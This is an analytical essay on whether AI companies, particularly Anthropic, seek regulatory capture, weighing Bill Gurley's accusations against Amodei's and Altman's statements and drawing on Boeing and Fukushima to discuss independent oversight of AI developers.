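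Altman's record is more mixed. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not exist yet, so he was not protecting its business. In May 2023, when he had that business to protect, he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. He wanted to spare open-source projects, and said that the rules should not slow down smaller companies or researchers and that strict licensing should apply only above some level of capability. Taken at face value, this would have spared most of the startups Gurley was worried about.

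In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The reversal weakens both the case for trusting his first position and the theory that he wanted licences to block open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free model close to OpenAI's best that January, so an incumbent hoping to outlaw such competition had more reason to ask for licences than in 2023. The simplest explanation may be that Altman changed his position to suit the new political mood in Washington.

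In 2023, Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition then outweighed safety as a reason for keeping models closed. He was explaining why OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, and most companies keep such work secret. He also expected safety to matter more as models improved. His remark comes closest to a confession, but it is not evidence for Gurley's charge that the companies wanted to turn the government against other people's open models.

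Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, concluded from long experience of "weighing corporate BS" that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) attributes the feud to a real disagreement about where the technology is going. Sacks saw gradual progress and a competitive market, while Clark feared systems that learn to improve themselves. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI could kill everyone. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned, but considered the company hypocritical because its work on AI made it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (Business Insider, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Gurley suspected people at Anthropic believed in something grander than profit, which he found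 "more scary".

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who believe in a regulation and people who profit from it. His example was the laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on the politicians. The two groups didn't need to meet or lie about alcohol for this to work.

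Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of AI vendors. He warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want because they understand how laws are made and the Baptists don't. He also suspected that some apparent Baptists were paid to worry by organizations such as universities and campaign groups.

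This theory is better than the accusation of lying. It fits Hinton's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and LeCun's word "inadvertently", and still predicts a rule that suits large companies. It also allows one person to have both motives. Amodei may fear AI and expect to profit from some of the rules he supports, and he may not know exactly how much each motive influences him.

Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule, but not whether legislators should pass it. Alcohol did harm people, even though bootleggers profited from bans on it. The theory applies equally well to opponents of regulation. Some people oppose AI rules on principle because they believe in free markets, and their allies include investors and chipmakers who would lose money under those rules. In 2025, Axios asked whether both sides were being hypocritical, noting that Sacks and others on the White House team came from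 wealthy technology interests, while Anthropic was spending billions to advance the technology it feared.

Capture theory is most useful for reading the details of a bill. A company that believes only the most powerful models are dangerous can accept an exemption for everyone else, whereas a company seeking protection from startups should resist one. Anthropic's position on SB 53 is some evidence of sincerity by this test, though limited, because the exempted companies had revenue under $500 million and were unlikely to threaten it soon.

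### Who should write the rules

Someone can accept that AI needs regulating and still not want AI companies to write the rules. Clark once made a similar point. In a passage that the blogger Boucher quotes, he warned that by default private companies would "do mass regulatory capture" while they built ever more advanced systems. He wanted governments to develop enough expertise of their own to have leverage over the companies before it was too late.

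Anthropic's role in SB 53 is uncomfortable on this view. The exemption protects startups, but Anthropic, which the law would regulate, proposed an early version of it and could have used the same access to get a clause that served itself instead. Legislators can't refuse to listen to AI companies, because the companies hold much of the knowledge about how these models behave. Disclosure laws like California's let outside researchers see some of that knowledge, but the laws work only if someone independent of the companies can judge whether the published tests were any good.

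## How Gurley's position changed and whether it answers the critics

Gurley does not appear to have answered any critic of the talk by name, whether Blank, Maguire or McCormick's readers, despite having plenty of chances. He made a podcast, BG2, with Brad Gerstner, and StationLM's *Regulatory capture in tech and venture capital* lists a February 2026 interview in which he discussed the subject with the journalist Kara Swisher. His later statements are best read as changes in his own position, though some are relevant to what the critics said.

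Gurley's position changed little for a while. A November 2024 episode of BG2 opened with a clip of the economist Milton Friedman saying he would abolish the federal departments of Agriculture, Commerce and Education but keep Defense. A profile of Gurley published with the transcript of *Ep20. AI Scaling Laws, DOGE, FSD 13, Trump Markets* (2024) still gives the Telecommunications Act and the Covid tests as his examples of regulatory capture. It adds a newer worry, that the United States would build a "cage" around its own AI industry while China advanced.

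Gurley also drew a better argument for open source from China. In *The Mistakes Even Experts Miss* (2026), an episode of The Knowledge Project podcast released on 9 June, he asked listeners to imagine two farming societies, one where farmers come to market only to trade and another where they must also share their best methods and so improve faster. He thought China's ten or so open models improved in the same way as the second society, because each developer could study the others' work. This was an advance on 2023, when he had only called the message against open source unfair, but he still did not address the harm that open models might do.

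Gurley also still made the charge of regulatory capture. In the same interview, he said expensive regulation could lead to "more oligopoly", and that some AI companies knew this and "are begging for regulation". He thought regulation would hurt the Chinese open models most, and said companies all over Silicon Valley were quietly using them. His old firm, Benchmark, had a financial interest in the issue. Business Insider reports that Benchmark put $75 million into Manus, an AI startup founded in China that Meta later bought for $2 billion. Manus built its product on other companies' models.

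### The Dr. Frankenstein theory

Eleven days before that interview came out, Gurley had offered a different explanation of Anthropic's conduct. On the All-In podcast of 29 May 2026, he called the company "a mystery" because he had never seen a company lead its field and also speak so negatively about what it made. According to StationLM's transcript, his "initial theory" was regulatory capture, and he thought Anthropic was close to getting the regulation it wanted. It lobbied hard, state by state, and many state legislators wished they had regulated social media sooner. But its warnings became so loud that capture no longer seemed to him enough to explain them.

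Gurley then spent a month reading about Anthropic and arrived at what he called the Dr. Frankenstein theory, which he found scarier than regulatory capture. He said he had met people who were excited about building "a species that's superior to humans" and felt it was their responsibility. "I don't think they think they're writing software," he said. "I think they're midwifing a deity here."

Gurley did not say who these people were, how many he had met or whether they worked at Anthropic. He introduced the theory with a story about Google co-founder Larry Page accusing Elon Musk of favouring the human species over AI. The story suggests that such views exist in the industry, but Page never worked at Anthropic. Otherwise Gurley relied on what Anthropic's people had published. He recommended the company's "constitution", a long document on how its model Claude should think and behave, and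 interviews with the philosopher Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character.

In this theory, Gurley conceded that people at Anthropic meant what they said about how powerful AI would become, whereas in 2023 he had attributed the companies' message about open source to fear of competition. He was insistent about this. When Calacanis described the benevolent god that Anthropic supposedly wanted to create, Gurley corrected him, "I didn't say it. Dario said it."

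But the sincerity that Hinton and Clark had claimed was about their fear of what AI might do. Gurley credited Anthropic's people with ambition and left out the fear, so his theory doesn't solve the mystery he started with. A company that simply wanted to create a deity would have little reason to keep telling the public how dangerous it might be. Real fear, combined with a belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, would explain why a company would both warn about AI and build it.

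Sacks noticed the gap and asked why people with such an ambition would also pursue regulatory capture. Palihapitiya answered with game theory. He said the strongest company would want to get its three or four rivals into a room, close the door and dominate them, under an overseer that understood the technology less well than the company did. He had always read Anthropic's moves as tactics for raising capital or pressuring competitors, though he allowed that Gurley's explanation could also be true. His reading is hard to disprove, because he could call almost anything Anthropic did a tactic. His point about the overseer is more useful, since a regulator that depends on a company for its knowledge is easy to mislead.

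Sacks then gave the most charitable account of the episode, suggesting that Anthropic's founders believe they are creating something "godlike" that therefore has to be safe. They left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously, and they think they care about it more than anyone else does. This account explains the warnings better than Gurley's theory. Sacks argued that such a belief can still end in capture, because a company that considers itself safe and its rivals reckless will want someone to stop the rivals, which would strengthen its own control of the industry.

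This version of the capture charge doesn't require anyone to lie, so Amodei's defence of his sincerity doesn't answer it. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller companies answers part of it. Sacks preferred to rely on competition among many developers, on models people can run on their own machines, and on antitrust law if one or two companies came to dominate.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no comment, which is not evidence either way. Its co-founder Chris Olah had recently said at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical on AI, that the character of an AI system was a question "for the humanities, for religion, for philosophy, for society at large". Olah wasn't responding to Gurley, but someone who wanted to build a god on his own terms would be unlikely to invite so many people to help decide its character.

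NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors* points out that Frankenstein's creation escaped his control. Many AI safety researchers fear that AI could do the same, so if Gurley is right about Anthropic, he has given a reason to supervise it more closely. He did not draw that conclusion. Calacanis asked him twice what AI regulation he would support, and he replied with his views on the Pope and Anthropic.

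Gurley's comments on the Pope, like his 2023 talk, left out regulation that works, an omission McCormick's harshest reader had complained about. Leo XIV had modelled his encyclical on one that Leo XIII wrote about industrial workers in 1891. Gurley said the earlier pope "got it dead wrong", because since then American child labour had fallen from 18% to zero, the working week had shrunk from over 60 hours to 34, and workplace deaths had fallen by a factor of 40. He credited technology, innovation and capitalism. Rising incomes do explain much of the improvement, and child labour was already declining before Congress acted, but regulation probably helped too. Congress restricted child labour and set a standard working week in 1938, and it created a federal agency for workplace safety in 1970. Leo XIII had himself asked for limits on working hours and on children's work.

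### What Amodei wrote

Gurley's main written evidence was "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay Amodei published in October 2024. Its title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem that ends with people living free of labour and "all watched over by machines of loving grace". Gurley thought this sounded like an overlord. He then quoted a sentence in which Amodei imagines "a capitalist economy of AI systems" that give humans resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward.

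Gurley stopped quoting before the end of Amodei's sentence, which adds in brackets that the systems would reward people "based on some judgment ultimately derived from human values". The missing words weaken Gurley's reading, because a deity would impose its own standards, whereas Amodei's systems would apply standards that came from people. Some of the worry remains, because people disagree about values and Amodei doesn't say whose values the systems would use or who could overrule the systems.

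Amodei also offers the idea very tentatively, in a sentence that begins "It could be". It is one of several guesses about an economy in which AI can do nearly all work, but Gurley presented it as Amodei's vision of the future. Amodei considers a universal basic income but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. He mentions "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a Cory Doctorow science fiction novel, and allows that people might stay economically valuable after all. "All of these solutions have tons of possible problems," he writes, and he warns that some outcomes could be exploitative or dystopian.

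Near the start of the essay, Amodei criticises the attitude Gurley accuses him of. He is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He could still be grandiose despite saying this, but anyone who cites the essay as evidence that he wants to create a god ought to mention the passage. All-In (2026) linked to the essay in its episode notes, so listeners could check for themselves.

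### The August exchange

Amodei does not seem to have replied to the Dr. Frankenstein theory. His long post of August 2026 answered Gavin Baker, who had said on All-In that he had heard that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", Fortune reports, though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to assume regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere see it as a restraint on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because the effect depends on what a particular rule contains.

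Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises the 21 August episode in which the hosts responded. Gurley does not appear in the summary. Much of the argument was about who should regulate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Critics on the show thought such a body would be slow and would protect incumbents. The alternative they discussed was the film industry's ratings system, which the studios run without reporting to the government. That would avoid creating an agency the companies could capture, but it would leave them to supervise themselves.

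### Boeing, Fukushima and outside evaluators

Within a month Gurley had rejected that kind of arrangement, at least as a way to make AI safe. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Among other things, he proposed giving independent evaluators much the same access to AI companies as employees have, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents, and assess models and their training. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Gurley objected on X the following Wednesday. *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, carries his post in translation.

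Gurley wrote that he disliked regulation because it is hard to design well and easy to capture, but that if people insisted on regulating AI, they should at least try to get the design right. If safety was the main aim, the regulator needed power over the companies and responsibility for the result. He thought that a friendly third party with many ties to the companies was flawed by design. As evidence, he cited two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and said that investigators had found capture to be the central failure in both cases.

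Gurley was right about Fukushima. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, whom he told readers to ask, led the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident. In 2012 the inquiry called the accident a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. Tepco knew more about its reactors than the regulators did and used this to resist or delay new safety requirements. The nuclear safety agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

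Gurley slightly overstated the findings on Boeing. The crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that these employees had conflicts of interest and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. But the committee gave as much attention to Boeing's rush to compete with Airbus, its mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and the information it withheld.

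The larger problem is that both regulators already had the power Gurley asked for. The FAA could ground an aircraft, and the Japanese agency could order a reactor to shut down. Both lacked independence, and the Japanese agency also lacked expertise. His examples therefore show that legal power isn't enough, but not that an outside evaluator must fail. An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies and hires nobody from them might judge a model more honestly than an agency with many employees who hope to work at those companies.

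Such an evaluator could still do little if a company ignored it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Amodei had compared its monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but bank supervisors get results because the government can punish a bank that disobeys. Gurley had reached the same objection from nearly the opposite starting point, since Karpf distrusts the AI industry and wants the government to restrain it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also thinks regulation is necessary but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

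Amodei may not have meant the evaluators to replace the government. In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted the day after the essay came out, Amodei said that "the government and the public needs to have a stake" in AI. By December he wanted Congress to go further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a second essay in which Amodei proposes a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build more advanced AI. A law would meet part of Gurley's objection if someone independent of the companies enforced it.

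### Keeping rivals out and weakening oversight

Gurley used "regulatory capture" to describe one problem in 2023 and another in September 2026. At the 2023 summit, he spoke about capture that keeps rivals out, as when Verizon and Comcast lobbied for a law against city wi-fi. His 2026 examples, Boeing and Fukushima, are cases of capture that weakens oversight. Boeing wanted the FAA to scrutinize its plane less, whether or not this affected Airbus. One of McCormick's readers had asked whether lobbying for weak rules counts as capture, and Gurley's new examples imply that it does.

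American aviation has had both problems. For decades the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) recalls that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Congress removed the board's control over routes and fares in 1978 and later abolished the board. New airlines started and fares fell, so less regulation was a good remedy for a board that kept rivals out. But Congress kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying kept getting safer.

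Less regulation would have been a poor remedy for the 737 MAX, because without the FAA, Boeing would have approved the entire design itself. Regulators with weaker ties to the company did better. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and most of the world had followed by the time the FAA acted two days later. Neither the United States nor Japan decided to regulate less after its regulator failed. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who approve designs on its behalf. Japan closed its nuclear safety agency in 2012 and set up a new one outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

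There is still a case for less regulation. A captured regulator can be worse than none if the public relies on its approval and stops asking questions. Without a regulator, insurers and courts might punish a careless company more reliably. But they work best when accidents are fairly common and the damage is small enough for a company to pay for. An AI accident on the scale that Amodei and Hinton fear could bankrupt the company responsible before it had compensated everyone.

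Gurley's own examples therefore favour a more independent regulator, and he came close to saying so, but he didn't explain how to get one or to whom it should be accountable. His 2023 proposal for faster disclosure of political payments would not have stopped the FAA from relying on Boeing's staff. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, wants a non-partisan agency guided by experts, but an agency that elected politicians cannot easily control is also harder for voters to correct. The power to hold back a dangerous model could also be used against a competitor's model. Gurley feared this in 2023, when he warned of an AI agency that would make software resemble the drug industry.
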